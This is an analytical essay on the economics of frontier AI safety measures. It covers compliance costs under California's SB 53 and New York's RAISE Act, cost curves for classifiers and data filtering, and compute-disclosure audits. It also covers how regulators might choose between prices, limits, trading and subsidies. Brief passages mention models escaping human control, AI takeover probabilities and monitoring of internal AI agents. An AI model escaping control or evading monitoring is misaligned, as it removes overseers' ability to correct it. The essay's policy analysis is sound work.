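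Fines don't belong in a compliance estimate, because a company that complies doesn't pay them. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) lists a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file its New York disclosure. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and the deadline is 1 January.

### How the thresholds protect small firms

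Most of the cost of this work is fixed. B's $697,500 would be 14% of revenue for a company that earns $5 million a year, but 0.14% for one that earns $500 million. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and the same cost would be 0.7% of revenue for a company at that threshold.

A company below the compute threshold has none of the developer duties, however much it earns. One that passes the threshold but earns less than $500 million must report incidents and publish a short release report covering details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. That might take a few hours. A start-up that only buys access to another company's model isn't a frontier developer. It is less clear whether a start-up that fine-tunes a large open-weight model is one, because the compute count includes the original training run, but it would have only the lighter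 duties while its revenue stays below $500 million.

The compute threshold is an imperfect measure of risk because a developer with efficient methods could train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and avoid the cost and the oversight. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

### The 17% figure and the EU's AI Act

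Some estimates express compliance costs as a share of AI spending. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites unnamed "industry estimates" that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year, that would be $170 million, or more than 240 times B's bill. The article's examples are rules on hiring tools and privacy, which apply to far more companies than the frontier laws do.

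The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and its partners also arrived at 17% in a 2021 study for the European Commission on the cost of the proposed AI Act, and the figure may have started there. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, drew on the study to project a cost of €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

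Both conditions make a large difference. If a tenth of a company's AI spending goes on high-risk systems and it already does half of what the act requires, the 17% falls to 0.85% of its AI spending. The study came before the EU added duties for general-purpose models, so its figures can't be used to estimate the cost of complying with the code of practice for those models.

### Language models as compliance officers

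Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, estimated hours another way. He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at companies subject to a rule, then asked how many hours compliance would take in the first year and in each later year. He did this for two California privacy rules, one on risk assessments and one on automated decisions, and for a proposed federal rule that would have required quarterly reports from companies with advanced models or very large computing clusters.

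| Rule | Period | Official hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | First year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| | Each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions | First year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| | Each later year | 36–108 | 40–150 | Above official |
| Federal reporting | First year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

ChatGPT's first-year cost estimates were below the official estimate for federal reporting and mostly below it for automated decisions. All three models gave higher estimates than officials did only for later years. The first-year figures therefore don't support Rinehart's conclusion that the models consistently gave much higher costs, which would suggest that officials systematically underestimate.

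Those later years account for most of the gap, with more than three-quarters of the models' hours coming after the first year. Over ten years, the official estimates for risk assessments total 282–444 hours per business, while those from Claude and Grok total 1,750–2,740, about six times as many. Rinehart reports a tenfold gap in dollars, but the official figure in that comparison is an average of three scenarios for how many businesses must comply, while the models' figure appears to be for the case where all of them must.

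Rinehart's dollar totals are about ten times too high. He puts the official ten-year cost of risk assessments at $4.4–7 billion, but the inputs, $207 million in the first year and $31–62 million in each of the next nine, come to $0.5–0.7 billion at his 2% discount rate. The models' totals are too high by a similar factor, so the ratio between the official and model estimates is more reliable than the dollar totals.

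The federal comparison also depends on the assumed number of companies. Officials estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for "between zero and 15" companies, and Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours each. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's answer.

There are good reasons to doubt some official figures. California's economists assumed that businesses would do the work themselves, but a small firm might hire a consultant at $148 an hour, which would raise the first-year cost of a risk assessment from $6,768 to $17,760. Industry groups told the federal government that 5,000 hours was far too low, though their members had an interest in a high number. Rinehart also cites a 2018 US Government Accountability Office review of 200 paperwork estimates, which found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million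 hours. The reviews of environmental rules described earlier also found errors in both directions.

The models could easily have overestimated the costs. A compliance officer has reason to ask for a generous budget, and a model playing one may imitate that. Much of the models' training text about compliance probably comes from law firms and consultants who sell compliance services. A model that splits a job into many small tasks can add a margin to each. Claude's estimate for federal reporting was four times ChatGPT's, so at least one of them was far off. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than agreement among three experienced managers, because the models were trained on much of the same text.

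A better test would be to ask models about older rules for which companies recorded their hours, then compare the answers with the records. Without that comparison, the exercise can't show which estimate is right, but it does give a reason to check the official figure for later years of 18 hours, or about two days' work. Even the highest answer would imply a low total cost under a frontier law. If ten developers each needed Claude's 1,140 hours at $150 an hour, the total would be about $1.7 million.

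### Delay, lost capability and risk

Hours-based estimates leave out what may be the largest costs. Both laws require the release report by the day a model launches. If an unfinished report delayed a launch by one day, a developer earning the $50 million a month assumed in earlier examples could lose about $1.7 million, more than twice B's paperwork bill. If a developer's framework committed it to a filter that also blocked legitimate biology, the estimate wouldn't include the lost usefulness.

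None of these estimates measures how much risk the laws remove, so they can't be used to set the width of a box on a cost curve. But an analyst can calculate how much risk the laws would need to remove to justify their cost. Ten companies with B's costs would spend about $7 million a year. Both laws count an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Counting only property damage, the spending would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident by 0.7 percentage points. Ten companies with A's costs would spend $1.7 million a year, so the laws would need to cut the chance by only 0.17 points, but those companies would also have fewer changes to make that could reduce the risk.

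## Building and comparing cost curves for different developers

No AI developer has published enough for outsiders to draw its full cost curve, but the steps for drawing one are fairly clear, and existing evidence covers some of them.

### The procedure

1. Choose one risk, such as amateurs using a model to make a biological weapon, and a unit for it, such as the share of test attacks that succeed. Published attack tests supply usable units, but there is no data for converting them into real harm.
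2. Fix the baseline. Safety frameworks and system cards describe what a company does now, but seldom what it would do without a given measure.
3. List the measures, including any that the developer rejected as too expensive, because those form the right-hand end of the curve.
4. Estimate a range for each measure's cost. Deployed systems supply compute and refusal figures for a few classifiers and probes, training experiments supply capability losses for open models, and regulators supply hours of paperwork. Companies publish almost nothing about the staff time or delay that individual measures cause.
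5. Estimate a range for each measure's abatement by running the same attacks with and without it.
6. Test the measures together. Anthropic has done this for its request and answer classifiers, but there seems to be no published test of filtering, refusal training, classifiers and account bans on one model.
7. Put the measures in order of cost per unit. Recalculate after each choice to allow for overlap.
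8. Repeat everything for the next developer with the same risk, unit and attacks. Hardly any data exists for this step, because only Anthropic has published costs in much detail.

Testing every combination soon becomes expensive, since six measures have 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A developer can switch classifiers and account bans on and off on a finished model, but it has to train a separate model to test data filtering. If filtering is the only one of the six that requires retraining, the developer needs two models and can test 32 combinations on each.

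### Three illustrative developers

Every figure in this example is invented. A classifier has a fixed staff cost of $10 million a year and adds 1% to inference spending, about the overhead Anthropic reports for its latest system. For a developer that spends I million dollars a year on inference, the cost in millions is

10 + 0.01 × I

A developer that spends $10 billion on inference pays $110 million, or 1.1% of that spending, while one that spends $100 million pays $11 million, or 11%. The fixed and variable costs are equal at $1 billion of inference spending. Well above that size, the total cost is close to 1% of inference spending, and further growth barely lowers the percentage.

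A third developer releases its model's weights for anyone to download. It also spends $100 million on inference for its own chat service, so the same classifier costs it $11 million. But the classifier runs on the developer's servers and has no effect on copies of the model that people run on their own machines. Data filtering still affects those copies, because it changes what the model learned before release.

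To draw the curves, suppose each developer starts with 100 points of risk from one kind of misuse. Data filtering removes half of this risk and costs $2 million in staff time plus 1% of training spending. The large developer spends $3 billion on training, the small one $50 million and the open-weight one $500 million. The classifier removes 80% of the remaining risk from people who depend on the developer's own service. At the open-weight developer, these people account for only a tenth of the risk, because the others would download the model.

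| Developer | Measure | Cost | Points removed | Cost per point | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Data filtering | $32 million | 50 | $640,000 | 50 |
| Large | Classifier | $110 million | 40 | $2.75 million | 10 |
| Small | Data filtering | $2.5 million | 50 | $50,000 | 50 |
| Small | Classifier | $11 million | 40 | $275,000 | 10 |
| Open-weight | Data filtering | $7 million | 50 | $140,000 | 50 |
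| Open-weight | Classifier | $11 million | 4 | $2.75 million | 46 |

The large developer's curve has two wide steps. The small developer's steps are just as wide but no more than a tenth as high. The open-weight developer's curve starts with a wide, low step for filtering, then jumps to $2.75 million for a classifier step only 4 points wide. The curve ends at 54 points, and spending more on the classifier would not extend it.

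Taking the cheapest measure first can waste money even when there are only two. Suppose the large developer must remove 80 points. If it starts with filtering, it still needs the classifier, and the two together cost $142 million. The classifier alone would remove 80 points for $110 million. An analyst with a fixed target should compare the cost of whole combinations before relying on the order of the steps.

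The small developer looks cheap partly because the example assumes that every developer faces the same amount of risk. That assumption fits risks from a few determined people who would use any capable model they could reach, but other risks grow with use. The large developer does 100 times as much inference as the small one, so suppose it faces 10,000 misuse attempts a year and the small one faces 100. If the classifier, used alone, blocks 80% of attempts at each developer, the large developer pays $13,750 per blocked attempt and the small one pays $137,500. If both face 100 attempts, the large developer pays about $1.4 million per blocked attempt and the small one's cost is unchanged. The large developer's cost per blocked attempt is therefore either a tenth of the small one's or ten times as high, depending on whether misuse attempts grow in proportion to use.

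Using ranges instead of single estimates can also change the order of the measures. Suppose the large developer's classifier would cost $80–150 million and remove 60–90 points on its own, while filtering would cost $20–50 million and remove 20–60. The classifier then costs $0.9–2.5 million per point and filtering $0.3–2.5 million, so either could be cheaper. An analyst can draw thousands of random values from the ranges and count how often each measure has the lowest cost per point. If filtering is cheaper in 95% of the draws, the order is fairly secure, but if it is cheaper in only 55%, the chart should show a tie.

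### Differences that size does not explain

Fixed costs make small developers' cost curves differ from large developers', but they matter much less among the leading developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion. A fixed cost of $10 million is about 0.06% of OpenAI's cloud spending and 0.15% of Anthropic's. If the leading developers' curves differ much, the main causes are probably differences in their customers, chips, staff and models.

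A developer's customer mix can change which measure comes first. If data filtering made the large developer's model worse at biology and the developer lost $50 million of business as a result, filtering would cost $82 million instead of $32 million, or $1.64 million a point. The classifier, at about $1.4 million a point on its own, would then be the better first choice. A developer with no customers in biology would still start with filtering.

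The cost of compute depends on what the chips would otherwise be doing. Suppose a developer rents chips at $2 an hour and earns $5 an hour from them when customers are waiting. A measure that needs a million chip-hours costs $5 million if it displaces customers, but little more than the electricity if the chips would have been idle. Developers can schedule data filtering for times when demand is low. A classifier that screens live conversations does most of its work when demand is high, so spare capacity lowers its cost less.

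Safety work can also take chips from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips among customers, capability research and safety research during a period of rapid progress. Taking chips from capability research gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models, while taking them from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. In the model, taking chips from customers costs less if completing this period would improve their service by more than a certain threshold. Below the threshold, it makes sense to take chips from capability research as well. The threshold depends on assumptions that are hard to check, such as how much people lose when progress is slower. Still, the model gives a reason why a chip-hour of safety work could cost one developer more than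 another, even at the same rental price.

Staff skill mainly changes the fixed cost. If an inexperienced team needs three times as much staff time to build the classifier, its fixed cost rises to $30 million. The large developer's total rises from 1.1% to 1.3% of inference spending, while the small developer's rises from 11% to 31%. Small developers can lower their totals by sharing the fixed cost. If ten of them split the original $10 million, each pays $1 million plus $1 million for its own compute, or 2% of its inference spending.

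A more capable model can require more expensive protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets out different plans for different levels of danger. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, the company plans to use classifiers, access controls, bug bounties and security controls. If a model could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, Anthropic plans to extend that protection to more uses. It also recommends that the whole industry protect such models with security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. A developer whose best model falls short of both thresholds avoids these costs but also has little of this risk to remove.

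### When a rival's model is less safe

An attacker blocked by one developer may succeed with another's model. Suppose the large developer's classifier stops 80 out of 100 attackers, but 72 of those 80 then get what they want from an equally capable rival model with weak safeguards. The classifier then prevents only 8 attacks, and the cost per attack prevented rises from about $1.4 million to $13.75 million, even though the classifier's compute overhead has not changed.

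Some companies' safety policies allow for this. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the 13 safety frameworks published by October 2025. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, compared a model's risk with that of competitors' models, either explicitly or by implication. Microsoft's and Amazon's wording was vague.

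OpenAI's clause had the most detailed conditions. The company could lower its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable protection. It first had to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's clause let it act earlier, when a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and in return it promised to press the US government for regulation.

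Williams and colleagues accept that the argument for such clauses is intuitive but doubt that it often holds. For it to hold for misuse, attackers would have to know about the riskier model and be able to switch to it easily. Two unsafe models would also have to be no more useful to an attacker than one, which they consider unlikely because models have different strengths. An attacker might use the best-known model even if a lesser-known one had weaker safeguards.

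The argument mostly fails for accidents. If a model gives dangerous health advice, the harm depends on how many people use it, and a rival's bad advice does not reduce that harm. Loss of control is similar. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. A competitor's conduct might therefore narrow the classifier's box on a curve for weapons misuse but leave its box on a curve for health advice unchanged. This is another reason to draw a separate curve for each risk.

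A company also needs to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival's safeguards work. It may not even know this about its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, so an outsider can easily underestimate them. An estimate of abatement that accounts for rivals should therefore have a wide range.

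Each company may be right that the risk it adds is small, but the combined increase can still be large. If five companies each accept an extra 2 points of risk as small, the total rises by 10. If every company follows the least careful one, that company can set the standard for the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer slows this process, but would still let the standard fall in steps.

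A company that weakens a safeguard may save less than the safeguard costs to run. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. A company that recognised a risk, protected against it and then removed the protection would also find it harder to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. The analyst should subtract these losses from the savings.

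Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that the company now begins with weaker plans for future safeguards and will strengthen them if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Existing protections stayed in place. The baseline for Anthropic's cost curve therefore depends on its competitors, because the same future safeguard might be something the company would do anyway if they strengthen theirs, but an extra cost if they don't.

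Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at comparable cost. Williams and Freund hope that other companies will make similar promises, which could start a race to the top. Much would depend on what "comparable" means. If the small developer in the example copied the large one's classifier, it would pay a tenth as much in dollars, but the cost would be ten times as large a share of its inference spending.

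### Surveys and shared tests

A survey could fill many of the gaps in step 4. Each developer would report the staff hours, chip-hours and days of delay caused by each measure, using records instead of memory. Developers should also report what changed the last time they spent more or less on a measure, because totals give only an average cost. Epoch AI tracks just five of the largest frontier developers, so readers could easily recognise a company from an anonymous answer. A neutral body would probably have to hold the answers and publish only ranges.

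Comparing abatement across developers requires a shared test, with the same questions, number of attempts and rules for judging success. Each developer's models also have to face equally skilled attackers. If three teams each spend 100 hours on each of three developers' models, a strong team can't make one developer look worse than the others. The teams should test the models in different orders, since they will learn as they go.

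There is some basis for this. Williams and colleagues cite companies that have collaborated on evaluations and methods that the UK's AI Security Institute has proposed for judging safeguards, though it is unclear whether companies commonly use those methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits of a whole company, covering its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. It grades audits by how much they can establish, with a basic level for all frontier AI and a higher one as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An auditor with that much access could also check a company's cost records, although there are still too few auditors for this work.

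### Verified compute disclosures

The most detailed plan for gathering cost data comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls for companies to report regularly how they use their chips and for independent auditors to verify the reports. The plan is meant to let a company prove it has slowed down, but the same records would supply some of the data for a cost curve.

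Dean and Larsen describe a system in which a company logs every job on its chips as one of four types: research and development, serving customers, internal use of models, or monitoring. Each entry would record who ran the job, when, on which chips and for how long, along with details such as the code, the datasets or the number of tokens. The company would then use both AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work, and estimate how much of its compute was idle.

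The monitoring entries are especially useful for a cost curve because each one identifies the jobs it was monitoring. An analyst could measure each product's overhead by dividing the compute used by a classifier by the compute of the model it guards. If they run on different chips, their compute must first be converted to a common unit. Suppose a classifier uses 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to guard a model that uses 400,000 hours on the newer GB200. Dividing the raw hours gives an overhead of 2.5%. But Epoch AI counts one GB200 as 2.53 H100s, so the model used the equivalent of 1,012,000 H100 hours and the overhead is about 1%.

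Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report about every two weeks, with the method, the conversion rates between chips and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The report would also describe perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random, with projects that use more compute more likely to be chosen. A sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one project that was actually capability work if such projects used 10% of the supposed non-capability compute, and a 26% chance if they used 1%.

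Auditors have to check that the jobs they can see match the report and that the developer has no hidden chips. Outside estimates are too rough to rule out hidden chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25–2.19 million. A company of that size could leave 300,000 H100s out of its report, and its reported total would still fall within that range.

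Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too easy to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% of total compute, even if companies had strong reasons to evade the audits. That might be good enough for tracking capability research, which takes 64% of compute in their example. But the safeguard classifiers take only 4%, so an error of that size would exceed their entire share. A cost curve would therefore need tighter checks on the monitoring entries than on the rest of the log.

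Companies also have to use the same rule for which compute counts as theirs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes cost and compute as attractive measures for AI rules, partly because outsiders can verify them. Accounting differences make verification harder. When a cloud company hosts Claude, Anthropic pays for the computing, but before 2026 OpenAI did not pay when Microsoft hosted its models. Running a classifier on hosted traffic would therefore have counted as a cost to Anthropic for Claude, but to Microsoft for OpenAI's models. Epoch AI estimates that the treatment of hosted models could change its compute figures for the two developers by 10–25%.

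Even perfect disclosures would cover only compute. They would not record staff time, lost sales or delay, and they contain nothing about abatement.

### Separating safety from capability work

How informative a log is depends on how its entries are labeled. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that still works when companies relabel their projects. Classifying everything an AI company does as "capability work" would meet both conditions, but would leave the company no room to do safety research with its remaining compute. They therefore exempt some work, and accept that the definition will sometimes count harmless projects as capability work because they consider it worse to miss projects that do advance capabilities.

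That bias makes sense for slowing AI progress, but it would distort a cost curve by leaving out the safety cost of work that serves both safety and capabilities, such as training on human feedback. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, so the curve would also omit the time of safety researchers who use few chips.

An analyst can avoid much of the labelling problem by comparing two versions of the same job. Suppose a training run with safety examples uses 100 units of compute, and the developer would have used 95 without them. The safety examples account for 5 of those units, however the run is labelled in the log. This method works well for measures that a developer can add or remove, but badly for basic research, because nobody knows which projects the developer would have started if it had not cared about safety. Such research is better reported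 as a separate total than assigned to a particular measure.

### Reasons to misstate costs

Companies would often benefit from exaggerating their costs. In the two-firm example from the first section, firm A could claim that its marginal cost rose as steeply as firm B's. A regulator who believed this would ask each firm to abate 4 units, instead of 6 from A and 2 from B. A's cost would fall from 180 to 80, but the total would rise from 240 to 320.

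A company that wants to seem responsible may also label ordinary product work as safety spending, which inflates the apparent cost of its safety measures. A company that wants regulators to require its own safeguard of everyone may understate the cost. Expensive rules can also discourage honest reports about risk. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had passed a higher threshold triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund explain that one reason Anthropic gave for changing the policy was that it discouraged such declarations.

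Dean and Larsen recommend publishing compute reports in documents where false statements carry penalties, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later moving to financial disclosures or filings under a stronger law. They warn that executives could still lie and that staff could hide work from executives. The figures can also be misleading even if no one lies, because a company can move capability research to outside chips that the report does not cover.

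Auditors can check a company's cost claims against records it keeps for other purposes, which are harder to manipulate. For example, they can compare claimed chip-hours with cloud bills and claimed staff hours with payroll. They can also ask for a short trial. If a company says that a classifier would add 10% to its costs, it can run the classifier on a random 1% of traffic for a week and let the auditor measure the added cost.

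## How cost curves could inform safety rules, subsidies and compute limits

A government could use cost curves to decide which safety measures to require, which developers to exempt, what to subsidise, and whether to tax risky work or limit it. Each decision needs different information.

| Decision | What it needs from the curves |
|---|---|
| Which measures to require | The order of the measures at each developer, and whether that order survives the uncertainty |
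| Which developers to exempt | How cost and risk change with size |
| What to subsidise | The gap between a measure's cost and what the developer gains from it |
| A price or a fixed limit | The slope of the curve and the likely error in it |

Economists have built models of some of these decisions, but without measured curves they have had to assume many of the inputs.

### Choosing which measures to require

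A regulator can require a specific measure, such as a classifier, or set a safety target and let each developer decide how to meet it. Requiring a specific measure wastes money when developers' cost curves differ. In the previous section's example, a classifier cost the small developer $275,000 per point of risk removed. It cost the open-weight developer ten times as much, because most of the risk came from copies of the model outside its control. With a target, each developer could choose its cheapest way to comply. The regulator could set one without knowing anyone's curve, but it would need a reliable test of whether a developer had met the target, and no such test exists for the most serious risks.

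Freedom to choose also helps only if the developer uses it to reduce risk. Redwood Research describes two situations in which that is likely. In one, the developer shares safety advocates' concerns but feels unable to stop building, perhaps because a competitor a year behind would be disastrous as the leader. In the other, the developer cares less about the risk but, under pressure from people who care more, adopts the measures they pick, up to a fixed cost. Employees who could threaten to resign might strike such a bargain. They know enough about the company to ask for useful changes and check that it makes them. In both situations the developer buys the most safety it can for the cost, so a cost curve should predict its choices fairly well.

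A cost curve fails to predict which safety measures a developer will choose when the pressure comes from people whose beliefs or priorities differ from those behind the curve. A company that wants to calm its staff will choose whatever calms them most cheaply. If outside assessors have to justify their findings to a particular audience, the company will work on what that audience finds persuasive. Legislators have to pick measures in advance, favour those that outsiders can verify, and fend off lobbying. Suppose a developer has $10 million to spend. Stopping its chatbot from making offensive jokes would please most of its critics but remove almost no risk of catastrophe. Better monitoring of the AI agents inside the company would remove a lot of risk, but few outsiders would notice. The developer would therefore fix the jokes, even though monitoring comes first on the cost curve.

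A legal cap on total risk would give the developer a reason to look for the cheapest real reduction, but the post's author doubts that governments will set a meaningful cap. The author expects AI companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% chance of AI takeover each year, and thinks a government that believed this would take far more drastic action than arguing over the percentage. If a company were found to meet such a cap, the author would suspect the assessment.

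This is a serious objection to using cost curves to forecast what developers will do. It is a weaker objection to a regulator using them to choose measures, although the regulator faces the same public and lobbyists. The author still considers cost-efficiency crucial for the few people inside a company who try to get cheap techniques adopted, and expects both kinds of situation to occur. Where outside pressure dominates, the author would judge a measure partly by how easy it is to explain and verify, and by whether it still works at a company that doesn't much care. A regulator could note those judgements beside each box on a cost curve, and they would sometimes justify choosing a more expensive measure.

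### What a point of risk is worth

A cost curve ranks measures but does not show how many are worth funding. That depends on the value of the harm avoided. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates this value from the roughly $10 million that US agencies assign to one life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US economic output per person. For about 340 million Americans, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion. At that value, the large developer's $110 million classifier would be worth funding if it cut the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 31 million. Jones's main calculation places no value on future generations, and including them would raise the figure.

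To find the best level of spending, Jones writes the risk as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where x is spending, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could remove and α is how well the spending works. The main case has a 1% risk over ten years, half of it removable, and assumes that a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The calculated optimum is 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that the average over 10 million simulations with different inputs was slightly above 8%, and that the best amount was zero in about a third of them. Jones concludes that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is over four times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so developers could not pay it out of their own safety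 budgets.

These spending figures are hard to reconcile with the model's inputs. Spending a year's GDP would cost about $85,000 a person. In the main case, it would remove 0.25 percentage points of risk, worth $25,000 a person, which is less than a third of the cost. The formula seems to count one year of spending but ten years of protection. With that corrected, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. The argument for spending still holds if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, spending a year's GDP would remove 1.25 points, worth $125,000 a person before discounting.

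The value of a point is therefore better supported than the recommended budget. The budget depends on α, the effectiveness of safety spending, which Jones had to guess because nobody has measured the abatement that a cost curve would show.

### Exempting small developers

A size threshold makes sense only for some risks. In the previous section's example, the classifier cost less per blocked attempt at the large developer if misuse grew with use, and less at the small one if it didn't. If misuse does grow with use, a regulator can calculate where to set the threshold. Suppose every $100 million of inference spending adds one point of risk, the classifier removes 80% of that risk, and the regulator values each point removed at $5 million. If the classifier costs $10 million plus 1% of inference spending, it is worth its cost only at developers that spend more than about $333 million on inference,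 so the regulator should exempt the rest.

If every developer carries the same risk regardless of size, exempting small developers gives up the cheapest risk reduction available. This could be true of a model that one determined person could use to build a weapon, since the developer's number of other customers hardly affects that risk. A revenue threshold suits harms that grow with use, but other harms are better covered by a threshold based on a model's capabilities. The training-compute threshold in the California and New York laws is a rough substitute for a capability threshold.

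Any threshold also gives developers a reason to stay below it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends accounting rules that limit gaming without discouraging developers from reducing risk. For example, a developer whose training run uses 0.98 × 10²⁶ operations is below California's threshold. Adding safety training that needs 3% more compute would bring the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶ and subject the developer to new duties. Leaving safety training out of the count would remove this disincentive, but developers would then have a reason to label ordinary training as safety training.

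### A price or a fixed limit

A government can charge developers for each unit of risk they leave in place, or it can fix the amount of risk they must remove. If it knew their costs exactly, it could get the same result either way. A standard result in economics, from Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper "Prices vs. Quantities", shows which is better when the government doesn't know those costs exactly.

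Suppose a regulator believes that a developer's marginal cost is 10q, where q is the number of units of risk removed, but the true marginal cost is 10q + 20. Removing each unit is worth 60 to the public. If the regulator charges the developer 60 for each unit of risk that remains, the developer removes 4 units, which is the right amount because its true marginal cost there is 60. If the regulator instead requires 6 units, as its own estimate suggests, the last two together cost 20 more than they are worth.

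Now suppose that the value of a unit falls quickly, from 300 for the first to 60 by the sixth, following 300 − 40q. The best amount is 5.6 units. The developer still responds to the charge by removing only 4, which loses 64 in value, while the fixed requirement of 6 loses only 4. In general, the advantage of a price over a limit is

σ²(c − b) / 2c²

where c is the slope of marginal cost, b is how fast the value of a unit falls, and σ² is the variance of the error in the cost estimate. With an error of 20 in either direction, σ² is 400. The formula gives an advantage of 20 for the price in the first case and 60 for the limit in the second.

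For AI, whether a price or a limit works better depends on the unit being regulated. Removing a percentage point of catastrophe probability is worth about the same whether it is the first or the tenth, which favours a price. But a government cannot measure that probability, so it would have to tax something it can count. Gilson reports that Jones has suggested a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, to fund safety research. Such a tax would fall on safety work and dangerous work alike. If the unit is capability, and danger rises sharply once a model can escape human control, a limit is safer because a small overshoot could be disastrous.

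Most proposals for slowing AI set limits, but on different things. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies Weitzman's reasoning to them. A rule that fixes how developers divide their compute also fixes when each new capability arrives but leaves the risk uncertain, while a ceiling on the risk leaves the length of the delay uncertain. A government worried mainly about a foreign rival would prefer to know the dates, and one worried mainly about catastrophe would prefer to know the risk.

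### Trading safety obligations

In the first section's example, firm B saved money by paying firm A to abate on its behalf. There seems to be no detailed proposal for AI developers to trade safety obligations in this way. Governments run markets in carbon permits even though a tonne of carbon dioxide harms everyone, whoever emits it, so the fact that one developer's failure could harm everyone does not by itself rule out trading. Whether trading is suitable depends more on how the developers' risks combine. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies two possibilities.

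If each developer has an independent chance of causing a disaster, trading risk one percentage point for another barely raises the combined risk when the individual risks are small. Two developers at 5% each have a combined risk of 9.75%, which rises to 9.84% if they trade until one has 8% and the other 2%. The increase is greater when the individual risks are large. Two developers at 40% each have a combined risk of 64%, compared with about 70% when one has 64% and the other 16%.

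Suppose only the developer that wins the race to build a powerful system can cause a disaster. Developer A has an 80% chance of winning and developer B has 20%, and each would cause a disaster 5% of the time if it won, so the overall risk is 5%. If A buys permission from B to raise its risk to 8%, and B lowers its own to 2%, the overall risk rises to 6.8%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, A would have to buy four points from B for each point it adds. The regulator would need to know each developer's odds of winning to set that rate.

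Trading safety obligations is least suited to preventing misuse, because attackers can move to whichever model has the weakest protection. If one developer pays another to add safeguards and drops its own, attackers can use the first developer's model. Enforcement is also a problem, because a developer that causes a catastrophe could not pay for the damage, whereas a power company that exceeds its emissions permits can pay a fine.

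A duty to fund safety research might be easier to trade than a duty to be safe, because published research can help every developer, no matter who did it. A company with plenty of chips and few safety researchers could pay a better-staffed rival or a university to do its share of the research, as long as an auditor checked that the work would not have happened anyway.

### Subsidising measures or developers

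A subsidy needs to cover only the part of a measure's cost that exceeds the developer's own benefit. If the classifier costs $110 million and brings the developer $90 million in reputation and avoided lawsuits, $20 million is enough. A government that didn't know this might pay the full $110 million. If ten developers each receive $20 million and six would have used the classifier anyway, the public pays $200 million for four extra classifiers, or $50 million each. Subsidizing fixed costs is often better, since the government can pay once for a good classifier design and let every developer use it.

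Jensen and colleagues study a broader kind of subsidy, cheaper compute. In their model, developers buy compute at a price r and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

odds of safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

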